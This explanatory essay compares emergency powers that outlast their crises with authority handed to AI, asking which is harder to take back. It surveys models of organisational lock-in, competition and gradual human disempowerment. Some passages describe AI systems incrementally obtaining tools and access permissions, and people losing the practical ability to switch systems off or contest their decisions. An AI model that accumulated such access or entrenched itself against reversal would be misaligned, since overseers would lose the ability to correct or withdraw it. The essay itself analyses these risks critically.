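# Is authority handed to AI harder to take back than legal emergency powers?

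## What it means for delegated authority to ratchet

Governments and organisations often hand over decisions on the understanding that they can take them back later. An emergency power is authority that a law or constitution gives a government for the length of a declared crisis. For example, a legislature may let ministers or the police do things that the law ordinarily forbids. AI delegation is when a firm or public agency lets an AI system make or carry out decisions that people made before, whether or not anyone reviews each one. Emergency powers have a long record of outlasting their emergencies. AI delegation has a short record, but there are different reasons to expect that it will also be hard to undo.

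Congress passed the US Patriot Act, an example of legal emergency power, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act widened law enforcement's powers to search and conduct surveillance. Many of the more controversial provisions had a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, and were due to expire on 31 December 2005. Congress granted several extensions while it bargained over changes, then made most of the provisions permanent (Vermeule 2008, *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*).

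One example of AI delegation is a company that uses a language model to sort incoming cases and propose an action on each, with reasons, for managers to approve. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls this kind of arrangement delegated judgement, because the proposals come with a plausible justification and suit managers who have little time. Nobody voted for the arrangement, and it has no end date. The company could switch the model off at any time if it still has people who can sort the cases.

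A ratchet is a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn only one way. Authority ratchets when it expands easily but is taken back only partly, slowly or with more difficulty. Persistence alone is not a ratchet, because people may keep something they still want, as hospitals have kept X-ray machines for a century.

### Higgs's account of government growth

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the ratchet idea its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan*, his 1987 book on the growth of the US federal government. According to the Independent Institute's summary of the book, the government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900 by conventional measures. Higgs argues that much of this growth came in jumps during the two world wars and the Great Depression, and that after each jump the government shrank, but not to its earlier size.

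He divided each episode into five stages: ordinary growth, sudden expansion, a plateau, retrenchment, and ordinary growth again. Government does shrink during retrenchment, but the episode is a ratchet because government settles above the level it would have reached at the old rate of growth and stays above it indefinitely.

Higgs's test is demanding, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government of size 100 grows by 2 per cent a year. A five-year crisis pushes it up to 160, and it then falls back to 120 by the end of the fifth year. Without the crisis it would have reached about 110, so the ratchet accounts for about 10 of the 20-point increase. If the government grows by only 1 per cent a year from then on, the old trend catches up with it after about eight and a half years, and by Higgs's test there was no ratchet because the extra growth was temporary.

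Higgs also cared more about the scope of a government's authority than about its spending. Hiring more soldiers at market wages raises spending, but conscripting them gives the government a new power over people's working lives, which can outlast the wartime budget. The same distinction matters for AI, since a firm's spending on software is a poor guide to how many decisions it has handed over.

*The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs, 2009) lists what keeps authority from falling all the way back after a crisis: some agencies keep operating, some emergency laws stay in force, some court decisions stand as precedents, and above all the public has different views about what governments should do. Higgs explains this last change as a result of learning. Officials who run wartime controls get better at running them. Citizens notice that the disasters they feared from the controls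 did not happen, and some of them build careers inside the new system. Meanwhile, almost nobody is learning how to make the old system work better. Higgs borrowed this idea from the economics of technology, where firms that use a technique find ways to improve it and so have more reason to keep it.

Economists still use the idea. Novak (2025), in *Endogenous Ratcheting*, applies it to the current series of crises and disputes the common view that recent decades were a time of austerity.

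### The objection that nothing stops the fall

In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the law professors Posner and Vermeule attacked the idea that emergency powers ratchet. Civil libertarians wanted judges to enforce the US constitution as strictly in wartime as in peacetime, partly because they believed each emergency would otherwise leave the president with more power than the last. Posner and Vermeule replied that this theory lacks a mechanism that would let powers rise but keep them from falling. On the face of it, a legislature that can grant a power by majority vote can withdraw it the same way.

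Executive power has grown, but Posner and Vermeule think long-term technological and demographic changes are a more plausible cause than a series of emergencies. They add that people who believe in the ratchet overlook trends in the other direction, such as the rise of individual rights. They also argue that even a real ratchet might not be bad, because the status quo sometimes ought to change.

The complaint about the missing mechanism applies more to the civil libertarians than to Higgs, who did name things that resist the decline after a crisis. The complaint about technology is a bigger problem for him. His test compares the actual government with the one that would have existed without the crisis, which nobody can observe. If railways, cars and telephones would have enlarged the state anyway, the trend without crises is steeper than it looks, and the lasting growth caused by each crisis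 is smaller, perhaps zero.

Posner and Vermeule also doubted that people who consent to emergency measures are as naive as the ratchet theory assumes. Some later evidence supports them. In the three terrorism statutes that Vermeule examined, two American and one British, the executive got substantially less than it requested. The Bush administration's first draft of the Patriot Act would have let the attorney general detain foreigners indefinitely on national security grounds without judicial review, but the final Act allowed seven days and added a right of review. House Republicans also insisted on sunset clauses over vehement objections from the president's negotiators, so the legislators who granted these powers did bargain over how to get them back. But three statutes are a small sample, and they bear on how easily authority expands, not on how easily it is withdrawn. On withdrawal, the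 Patriot Act supports the ratchet theory, because Congress later made most of the expiring provisions permanent.

A defender of the ratchet could reply that people in a crisis overestimate their security needs and discount the value of liberty. The law professor David Cole offered this psychological explanation in 2002, and the constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet quotes it in *Defending Korematsu?* (2003). It would explain why authority expands too far in a crisis, but not why it stays expanded after fear fades. Tushnet also found a pattern that runs against the ratchet. Americans came to regard some wartime measures as mistakes, above all the detention of Japanese Americans, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Korematsu* in 1944. On his relatively optimistic account, the memory of each mistake narrows what the government attempts in the next war.

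In *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies*, Tushnet (2004) responds to Posner and Vermeule. He agrees with them that the evidence for ratchets is weak, but he thinks officials mostly use an emergency to enact what they already wanted, because the crisis softens the objections from other people that had held them back. Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, accept that emergencies widen what is politically possible, and dispute only the claim that the results are usually bad. They credit the Civil War with the emancipation of the slaves and the Depression with social security and labour regulation.

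In conceding this, they remark that it is always hard to change the status quo, which comes close to supplying the mechanism they had said was missing. In ordinary politics, a proposal needs votes, time and attention, and opponents can block it. An emergency suspends these obstacles for a few months, and a new power gets through. When the obstacles return, they protect the new power, because repeal is now the proposal that has to overcome them. This doesn't require anyone to be irrational, only that powers be easier to grant than to withdraw. Whether they are in a given case is a matter for evidence, and Tushnet's pattern of learning shows that they are not always.

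Showing that delegated authority ratchets requires explaining what stops each kind of delegation from being reversed, as well as observing that authority rose and has not come down. For emergency powers, the possible causes are political friction, agencies with clients, precedent and habit. For AI delegation, they are mostly different.

One possible cause of ratcheting is pressure inside the organisation. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, warns that organisations under productivity pressure "ratchet delegation upward". The framework's design assumes this, without measurements to support it. Another possible cause is competition. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an economy in which each firm gains by automating, but its layoffs reduce the demand that all firms depend on. In the model, firms automate more than is good for them collectively, and market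 forces don't correct this. The result depends on laid-off workers not recovering their full income, and the effect may be too small to detect if new jobs appear fast enough. The model covers a single period, so it explains why firms automate too much together but not what happens when one later wants to reverse course.

Posner and Vermeule treat technology as something that would have enlarged executive power without any ratchet. With AI, though, better technology may be the whole reason that decisions stay with the model. If a model sorts better each year than people would, a company that keeps it is like the hospital that keeps its X-ray machines. The ratchet claim applies only where an organisation wants the decisions back, or would never have handed them over knowing what it knows now, and still does not take them back.

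### Two kinds of protection

Entrenchment, in its most general sense, means that change has become more difficult than it otherwise would or should be. Lawyers usually look for it in formal rules, such as a supermajority requirement or a statute that declares itself unrepealable. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs argue that politicians get the same result by other means. Their best example is Social Security, the US state pension. Congress could repeal it with an ordinary statute, but it survives because it created millions of beneficiaries who defend it, and Franklin Roosevelt designed it with that in mind.

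Formal entrenchment here means that a legal rule protects an arrangement, so ending it takes a vote, a court ruling or an official act. Practical entrenchment means that the arrangement could lawfully end at any time, but ending it would hurt whoever did so. This is a little broader than what Levinson and Sachs describe, because the politicians they discuss usually intend the effect. A firm that dismisses its claims handlers after buying a claims model makes that decision harder to reverse, even if it didn't mean to.

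Emergency powers and authority handed to AI can each be entrenched both formally and practically. An emergency agency with thousands of staff has practical protection as well as its statute, and a long supply contract gives an AI system some formal protection. Formal rules can also make a power easier to end, because a law can require a vote to keep the power, as a sunset clause does, instead of a vote to repeal it. Practical entrenchment has no equivalent mechanism.

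Levinson and Sachs end up doubting their own concept of entrenchment, because once it covers every policy that has built its own supporters, it becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary success. The problem is at least as bad for AI, since a system that everyone finds useful and a system that nobody dares to drop can look alike from outside. It therefore helps to measure something more specific than whether a system stays in use.

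### How strong a ratchet is

The most obvious measure of a ratchet is how much authority the AI keeps after people try to take it back. Authority on paper can be misleading here. Park draws on an old distinction in economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A company might restore human sign-off on every case and recover very little authority if the model still writes the proposals. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes how human overseers who get approval requests too often may start approving by rule of thumb and end up with only nominal authority.

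Duration is a separate measure of the ratchet. Egypt's state of emergency lasted from 1981 to 2012 and Algeria's from 1992 to 2011, according to Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* (2020). The total length overstates the ratchet if the danger was real for part of the time, so only the years after the original reason has gone should count. Those years are hard to count when an emergency has no clear end, as with the war on terrorism, which Tushnet observed is more like a condition than a war. They are also hard to count for AI delegation, which does not start from a crisis. Emergency powers with short formal terms can also last a long time through renewal. Spain renewed its Covid-19 order every 15 days, and some US national emergencies have been renewed annually for decades.

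The third measure is the reversal gap, the distance between the advantage that makes an organisation adopt AI and the disadvantage that makes it go back. A firm that adopts a system once it is 5 per cent cheaper than people, and returns to people only once it is 10 per cent more expensive, has a gap of 15 points. If the gap is zero, there is no ratchet, because the firm goes back at the same relative cost at which it adopted the system. For emergency powers, a rough equivalent is how far a threat must fall below the level at which lawmakers granted a power before they withdraw it.

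The amount of authority handed over and how long it lasts don't always go together. The Patriot Act gave the executive less than it wanted, but most of the disputed powers became permanent, so a modest amount of authority has lasted a very long time. A firm might hand nearly all of its customer service to AI and take it back within a year. Which of these is the stronger ratchet depends on which measure is used.

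### What exactly comes back

It also matters what an organisation is trying to reverse. The mildest change is to switch suppliers, replacing one AI system with another while leaving the decisions with AI. The switch still matters because the supplier holds some authority of its own. Park describes a "stacked delegation", in which a company delegates judgement to a model whose limits the supplier has already set. The company can change its prompts and workflows but cannot relax those limits.

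Park tested this on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, the stage at which a vendor steers a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The models faced 20 two-option business scenarios, and Park varied the context to see whether legitimate pressures would change their recommendations. The trained Llama moved substantially less than the untrained one, and the commercial models were about as rigid or more so. The shift needed to bring a model down to even odds grows steeply as its preference gets stronger. Park measures that shift as the distance between the two probability distributions, which is 0.51 for a model that favours an option 90 per cent of the time and 1.61 at 99 per cent. A company stuck with such a model might well want to switch vendors, but it would then face the new vendor's limits, and its own people would make no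 more of the decisions than before.

Rollback in the strict sense means returning delegated decisions to people, or to the body that held them before. *HAIF* treats this as routine when one organisation does it for one kind of work. The team keeps a register of what it has delegated and why, and can reassign any item to a person without friction or stigma. This assumes that someone is available who can still do the work, which may be the hardest condition to meet in a large system.

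Rollback across a whole sector is different because it involves rivals. If one firm, agency or state unilaterally returns decisions to people, some of the work may move to rivals that keep delegating. The share of a rollback's effect lost this way is called leakage. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, excess automation is worst in fragmented industries that use the most capable AI, which are also the industries where an agreement among rivals would need the most parties. Legal emergency powers mostly lack this problem, since a parliament that repeals its own surveillance law does not usually lose business to other parliaments.

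The two kinds of delegation also have opposite defaults. Good Authority's review of pandemic orders in nearly 60 democracies found sunset clauses in more than 90 per cent of them, with terms from seven days in New Zealand to two years in the United Kingdom. Virtually all of those governments extended their orders, but each extension took an official act, whereas an organisation keeps its AI systems unless it acts to remove them.

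| | Legal emergency power | AI delegation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who grants it | A legislature or constitution, by a public act | A firm, agency or individual manager, often without a recorded decision |
| What ends it by default | Usually a set date, unless someone renews it | Nothing |
| Who can revoke it | The legislature, sometimes a court or the executive itself | The organisation that uses the system, at any time; lawmakers, for a whole sector |
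| Who pays for revoking it | Officials who lose the power, and the public if the threat returns | The organisation that withdraws, and more so if its rivals do not |

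## The argument that AI delegation is harder to reverse

The argument that authority is harder to take back from AI than from a government with emergency powers rests on four claims. No deadline forces an organisation to decide whether to keep its AI system. An organisation that gives the system up puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. Organisations also adapt their staffing, procedures and software to the AI, so giving it up becomes harder each year. Finally, no single vote can undo thousands of separate decisions to delegate.

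The literature defending these steps is mostly about AI alone, so the comparison with emergency powers comes from combining its premises with the record of emergency law. The literature relies mainly on arguments and models, with very little data.

### No date forces a decision

A sunset clause requires the people who want to keep a power to win a vote to renew it, and their opponents can demand changes in exchange for their support.

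An organisation can keep using an AI system without anyone's consent. If its software contract runs out, it only has to choose the next supplier. *Rights vulnerability* (2026), by the campaign group Open Rights Group, proposes sunset clauses for AI in the public sector, along with periodic audits and procurement rules to avoid dependence on one vendor.

Often nobody agreed to the whole delegation. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) describes a typical sequence in which an organisation lets an AI system make recommendations, then carry out low-risk actions, use more tools, handle exceptions, retry failed actions on its own, and eventually obtain new access permissions as it needs them. Each change brings a visible gain, while the loss of control is spread thinly across them. Congress, by contrast, voted on the Patriot Act as a package, and its members could bargain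 over the parts. The paper does not draw this contrast, and because it is theoretical, the sequence is a plausible description rather than an empirical finding.

How much this step adds to the argument depends on how well expiry dates work. Congress made most of the Patriot Act's expiring provisions permanent, so an expiry date ensures that lawmakers decide whether to renew a power, but they may still keep it.

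### Competition keeps the decisions with the AI

Posner and Vermeule objected that the ratchet theory of emergency powers offers no mechanism to stop a power from shrinking again. For AI, competition could be that mechanism. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that managers who refuse to let AI guide their decisions will fall behind competitors who accept it. Once an organisation has to match the speed of AI-run operations, it needs more AI to keep up, and the systems move from writing emails to supervising departments and supply chains. This can happen without anyone intending it, because each step saves time or money.

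They make the same argument about armed forces. A state that removed AI from its military would be weaker than its rivals, so governments would have to rely on automated defence even if they disliked it. The paper offers no data for this, but its recommendations illustrate the pressure, since it advises states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and to integrate AI carefully into command and control.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that the law gives firms that use AI a competitive advantage. Employers must deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. A firm that returns work to people takes on those costs again, while rivals that still use AI largely avoid them.

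Shu and Wei put the pressure on a single organisation into an equation for its costs:

$$C(t) = w_H H(t) + w_A A(t) + L(t)$$

Here $H(t)$ is the amount of human review at time $t$ and $w_H$ is its price, $A(t)$ is the number of tasks that AI handles and $w_A$ is the price per task, and $L(t)$ is the cost of delay. Suppose an insurer processes 1,000 claims a day with AI at 50p each, pays for 100 hours of human review at £40 an hour, and loses £1,500 to delays, for a total of £6,000. A rival that cuts review to 20 hours, and so reduces its delay costs to £400, pays £1,700. If the rival later restores full review, its costs rise by £4,300 a day while its competitors' costs do not.

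Shu and Wei assume that organisations minimise this cost while meeting some standard of service. Their equation has no term for the cost of being unable to change course later, so the insurer may come to regret the cheapest choice. But if errors accumulate until the insurer no longer meets the standard, it has to restore some review whatever its rivals do.

Competitive pressure to use AI also lasts as long as rivals use it, whereas the argument for emergency powers weakens once a war or epidemic ends, although an open-ended threat such as terrorism can sustain it. This difference is an inference from both literatures, and it is probably the strongest reason to think that AI delegation will be harder to reverse.

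Competition does not always make delegation hard to reverse, though. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models an organisation that gives each piece of work to whoever does it at the lowest cost, after allowing for risk. Once AI becomes cheaper than a person, the work does not go back to that person as long as human costs and organisational constraints stay the same. But the model assumes that switching is free, so the reversal gap is zero, and the work would return at once if new regulation or a rise in AI risk made the person cheaper again.

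A ratchet could still arise if every insurer would prefer to have people decide contested claims if the others did too, but none could afford to switch first. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models a similar trap for individual users, who delegate more than they would like because most others already do.

### The organisation rebuilds itself around the AI

Even without competitors, an organisation may find that leaving gets harder with time. Shu and Wei explain this with a model of how an organisation distributes its work. Tasks tend to go to the candidate $i$, which could be an AI system or a team of people, with the highest score on

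$$U_i(t) = \frac{q_i(t)}{c_i(t)} + \eta\, m_i(t)$$

The quality of the candidate's work is $q_i$ and its cost is $c_i$, so the first term is quality for money. The second term covers everything else in the organisation that suits this candidate: $m_i$ measures the fit, and $\eta$ sets how much the fit counts. Fit grows with use:

$$m_i(t+1) = m_i(t) + \delta\, s_i(t)$$

The candidate's share of the tasks is $s_i$, between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is the fit it gains from doing all the work for one period. In an office, a model gains fit as dashboards are redesigned around its outputs, managers cut staff, employees stop practising the procedures for unusual cases, and other software is set up to take machine-written input.

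As an invented example, suppose people's quality for money is 1.00, people and AI start with the same fit, $\eta$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.05 a year. The organisation adopts the AI as soon as the AI's quality for money passes 1.00. After four years of doing all the work, the AI has gained 0.20 of fit, so the organisation returns to people only if the AI's quality for money drops below 0.80. The reversal gap is 0.20, and it grows to 0.50 after ten years.

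Shu and Wei add a third equation, $q_i(t+1) = q_i(t) + \psi\, s_i(t)$, in which use also improves quality at a rate $\psi$, because the system learns from more feedback and data. This makes the AI less likely to fall to the quality at which the organisation would go back to people, but it does not change that threshold. Only the growth of fit makes an organisation keep a system that does worse than people would. Shu and Wei give no values for $\eta$, $\delta$ or $\psi$, and they say the model still needs calibrating sector by sector.

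Higgs described much the same process in wartime government, where officials got better at running controls and almost nobody practised the alternative. Both kinds of delegation therefore become harder to reverse over time. The difference with AI, if there is one, is that nothing interrupts this process. If a law required the organisation in the example to decide again after two years, it would face a gap of 0.10. Without such a date, the question may not come up until year ten. None of these authors makes this connection between expiry dates and path dependence, but it follows from the equations.

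Some of the obstacles to taking a task back from AI build up before the AI arrives. When people expect AI to take over a task, firms stop training staff for it and workers stop learning it, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. A firm that later wants the task back may find few people to hire, even among its competitors' former employees.

Park describes a barrier to reversing delegation that doesn't depend on skill or software. Some decisions are hard because colleagues disagree about what matters, for example whether to put safety before speed. Handing such a decision to an AI system lets the organisation avoid the argument, because the system rules out certain options and the result looks technical. Park suggests that organisations will prefer to delegate these decisions and may then lose the ability to settle them internally. Taking a decision back would mean having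 the argument again. Park presents this as a possibility and leaves the modelling to future work. Tushnet attributes a similar effect to emergencies in politics.

There is little direct evidence on how hard it is to go back to working without AI. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, found some by accident. In an earlier experiment, with data from February to June 2025, it had found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20 per cent slower. In August 2025 it began a larger experiment with newer tools, and significantly more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR concluded that the new results did not reliably measure productivity.

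The developers' refusals show that people can become unwilling to give up AI, even for a study, but not whether the developers were locked in or simply found the tools useful. METR leans towards the second explanation, as it thinks the refusals probably made its estimate of the speed-up too low.

### Sahoo's chain from inefficiency to irreversibility

Sahoo (2026) gives the most complete account of how delegation could become permanent. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* describes a possible future in which governments allocate public resources with help from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

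The argument begins with AI systems that select information for its power to hold attention. These systems push sudden, emotional issues to the top of the agenda, and officials have to respond quickly. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive, so governments delegate more to AI. Officials who deliberate less lose the expertise and standing to challenge the AI's recommendations. Once this capacity falls below some threshold, rebuilding it costs more than any budget-conscious institution will pay. People still vote and legislatures still pass budgets, but they no longer make the real decisions.

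Sahoo models the loss of capacity with the equation

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[C_t \text{ unused}])$$

$C_t$ is the human capacity to contest and change AI decisions. $D_t$ is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation, and $\delta$ is the yearly loss that full delegation causes. The last term subtracts a further $\alpha$ in years when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets $\delta$ at 0.08 and $\alpha$ at 0.09, using research on outsourcing, privatisation and the decay of skills. A government that delegated everything and never used its own capacity would lose 17 per cent of its remaining capacity each year, leaving about 47 per cent after four years and 16 per cent after ten.

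In Sahoo's simulations, capacity reaches the threshold after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 12 with faster erosion and 40 to 50 with slower erosion. Standard safeguards, such as registers through which people can contest AI decisions, delay the threshold without preventing it. All these scenarios reach the threshold largely because of the form of the equation, although Sahoo takes the shared outcome as a sign that the result is robust. No term represents hiring or retraining, so capacity can only fall or stay level, and any steady amount of delegation eventually pushes it below any threshold, whatever the rates. If Sahoo is right, the simulations give some indication of timing, but they offer little evidence about whether recovery is possible.

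Sahoo also reports that inflation-adjusted US federal spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from 150 billion dollars in 2007 to 92 billion in 2024, and never recovered from the 2008 financial crisis. He gives the same fall as about 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending, which cannot be right for a budget of several trillion dollars. Even if the dollar figures are correct, they describe a crisis displacing other spending and involve no delegation to AI, so they fit Higgs's theory of crises at least as well as Sahoo's theory of AI.

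### No single vote undoes it

A legislature can end an emergency power by repealing one statute. AI delegation consists of many separate choices by firms, agencies and individual managers, and often nobody has a list of them. Shu and Wei argue that as AI-mediated decisions multiply, it also becomes harder to trace a result to the person responsible. They express this inverse relationship as a formula, but they assume it rather than derive it from evidence.

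Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. Switching off one AI system may achieve little if other systems or people have already acted on its outputs. An organisation can also keep legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, while having no workable alternative to it. Sienicki and Sienicki judge delegation by whether it remains reversible in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the extreme case to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without severe consequences.

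A legislature could ban AI from a whole sector with a single statute, but the ban would be harder to carry out than the repeal of an emergency power. When a power to detain suspects lapses, the police stop detaining people under it, and nobody has to do that work by other means. If a law removed AI from insurance claims, the claims would still arrive, and thousands of insurers would need people to assess them from the day the ban took effect.

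Kulveit and colleagues give a further reason to doubt that legislatures would act. People influence institutions openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them: firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. As AI replaces people in these roles, governments and firms lose a reason to respond to them, including when they ask for decisions to be returned to humans. Public payments to people who have lost their wages would not fully solve this, because they would give the government more leverage over its citizens.

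This suggests a deep difference from emergency powers, although Kulveit and colleagues don't discuss it in those terms. A government that rules by decree still depends on police officers who can refuse orders and taxpayers who can stop cooperating, so the people who could end the emergency keep their leverage. With enough delegation to AI, they might lose it.

The evidence for this part of the argument is indirect. Labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent of the economy. These figures measure how much the economy depends on people today, but not what would happen if it depended on them less. To address that question, Kulveit and colleagues use the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. Such governments tend to be less accountable, but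 they still rely on human soldiers and officials, so the comparison covers only part of the change. The argument is also about whole economies, and gives no reason to think that one insurer with a claims model would struggle to go back to handling claims without it.

Sienicki and Sienicki think practical irreversibility can be avoided. An organisation can keep independent fallback systems, retain people who know the work, and rehearse the transition before it is needed. But it has to pay for these every year, even when nothing goes wrong. In Shu and Wei's cost equation, the retained staff appear only as an expense, which a competitor can cut.

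## The argument that AI delegation is easier to reverse

Some of the same facts suggest that authority handed to AI should be easier to take back than emergency powers. A firm can stop using an AI system without asking anyone, and it loses money if the system does the work badly. Thousands of firms can each decide for themselves, and the software cannot punish people who want to remove it. None of this is true of emergency powers.

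Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made much of the argument about competition, and the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney supply evidence about coercion. The points about repeal and the number of separate decisions are inferences, as is every comparison between AI and emergency law.

### Nobody has to repeal anything

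Repealing a law takes the agreement of several veto players, the people or bodies that must consent to a change. In the United States they ordinarily include both houses of Congress and the president, who may be the person holding the emergency power. A manager who wants to stop using an AI model that handles claims needs at most a budget-holder's approval. The manager can cancel the subscription or let the contract lapse, and a court is unlikely to do more than award the supplier the rest of its fee.

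Firms have internal politics too, but far fewer people can block a decision in a firm than in a government. The political obstacles that keep emergency powers in place therefore give little reason to expect that authority delegated to AI will become hard to take back.

Organisation theorists have generally taken for granted that an organisation can revise the authority it delegates. Park reviews the classic theories of delegation and finds that they assume delegating is risky, but that the organisation sets its own decision boundaries and can revise them through incentives, monitoring and internal controls.

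Software also allows smaller reversals than repeal does. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) recommends designing systems so that people can undo individual actions. It also recommends circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a set safety threshold. Financial markets gained new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

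AI delegation otherwise lacks an event that forces someone to decide whether to continue it, and a circuit breaker partly provides one. A sunset clause takes effect on a set date however officials have used the power, whereas a circuit breaker can trip on any date, depending on what the system does. Narayanan and Kapoor don't draw this comparison. A breaker helps only where a firm has installed one and set the threshold sensibly, and in most industries firms aren't required to do either.

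### Bad delegation costs money

Competition pushes firms to delegate work to AI, but it also hurts firms whose AI does the work badly. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will be the main thing keeping people in control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay is self-driving cars, where they think companies' safety records caused their commercial results. Waymo deployed cautiously and had the best safety outcomes of the four companies they compare. Cruise moved faster, had worse outcomes, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and the result is still open.

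Four companies are a small sample, and a regulator did much of the damage to Cruise by revoking a licence. The bigger difficulty is that the winner was another AI company, so for the industry as a whole, Cruise's failure was closer to a change of supplier than to taking authority back from AI. Competition removes bad AI, but it returns work to people only when no better AI is available.

Firms may reverse delegation to AI agents fairly often while the agents remain unreliable. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper whose coauthors include Kapoor and Narayanan proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. A model that gets 95 per cent of claims right may still be unusable if nobody can tell which 5 per cent it gets wrong. A firm that adopted the model because of its accuracy then has a reason to go back, though that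 reason weakens as reliability improves.

Competition also corrects only the errors that somebody notices. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. One variable in its training data recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool had partly learned from diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets can fail in this way. When a car crashes, people blame the manufacturer at once, but the harm from a social media feed is much harder to trace. They think competition from TikTok pushed other platforms towards more algorithmic recommendation, and that market forces were arguably too weak to correct it.

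When a government misuses an emergency power, its citizens cannot quickly switch to a domestic rival. They can vote for the opposition, but only every few years, with one vote covering every issue.

### Thousands of chances to go back

A single vote can neither undo thousands of separate delegations nor keep them in place. Each firm can take back authority for its own reasons, and for only part of its work if it likes.

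The number of decisions matters less than it first appears to. Suppose 1,000 insurers each have a 5 per cent chance every year of returning contested claims to people, and none later hands them back to AI. After ten years about 400 will have returned them. If a single emergency statute has the same yearly chance of repeal, then after ten years there is a 40 per cent chance that the whole power has gone and a 60 per cent chance that all of it remains. The expected amount of reversal is the same in both cases, but among the insurers some reversal is almost certain.

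Those early reversals let customers and regulators compare the insurers that dropped the model with those that kept it. When a country is under an emergency law, nobody can see what would have happened without it, and the same problem weakened Higgs's test of government growth. The comparison between insurers is less useful if they all buy from the same two or three suppliers or match each other's prices, because they will then tend to keep or drop the model together.

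Slow adoption would also make delegation easier to reverse, because people would still be doing more of the work themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that benefits and risks arise when organisations deploy AI, and that this gives people and institutions many points of leverage. They distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but people and organisations take far longer to change how they work. Their 2025 essay cites a study from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, so the figures illustrate the lag better than they describe current use.

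Instant release means people now have to decide repeatedly whether to use AI for a particular task. Narayanan and Kapoor think people decide against it the vast majority of the time. But these are decisions about whether to start using AI, so they are weak evidence of how hard it is to stop.

The essay's historical example suggests that delegation is easy to reverse only at first. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to show that diffusion is slow. It also implies that a factory that had only replaced its steam engine with an electric motor could have switched back, while one redesigned around the production line would have had to rebuild again.

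Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident about knowledge work. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they describe much of it as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering, in which AI compresses the middle layer and the outer two resist automation however capable the models become. If they are right, a firm that adopts coding agents will keep people who know what the software is for, and it would need them to take the work back. However, those people may no longer be able to write the code themselves.

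### Software cannot arrest its critics

Emergency powers often let a government detain and censor the people who would otherwise campaign or rule against it. Lührmann and Rooney give the example of Turkey in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). After a failed coup in 2016, the president declared an emergency that allowed him to issue decrees with the force of law. The government jailed more than 40,000 people accused of plotting the coup, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs, shut down 1,500 civil groups and arrested journalists.

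Lührmann and Rooney tested whether emergencies usually go with democratic decline. They combined records of declared emergencies in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 with ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute, which draws on more than 3,000 country experts, and controlled for other influences such as economic development and inequality. The ratings show 54 cases in about forty years in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) reported that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), the second edition of the same paper, put the figure at 75 per cent.

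This is a relative increase. If a democracy had a 2 per cent chance of starting to erode in a normal year (an invented rate), an emergency would raise that chance to 3.5 per cent, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage. But in the earlier analysis, 86 per cent of the democracies whose decline coincided with an emergency eventually collapsed.

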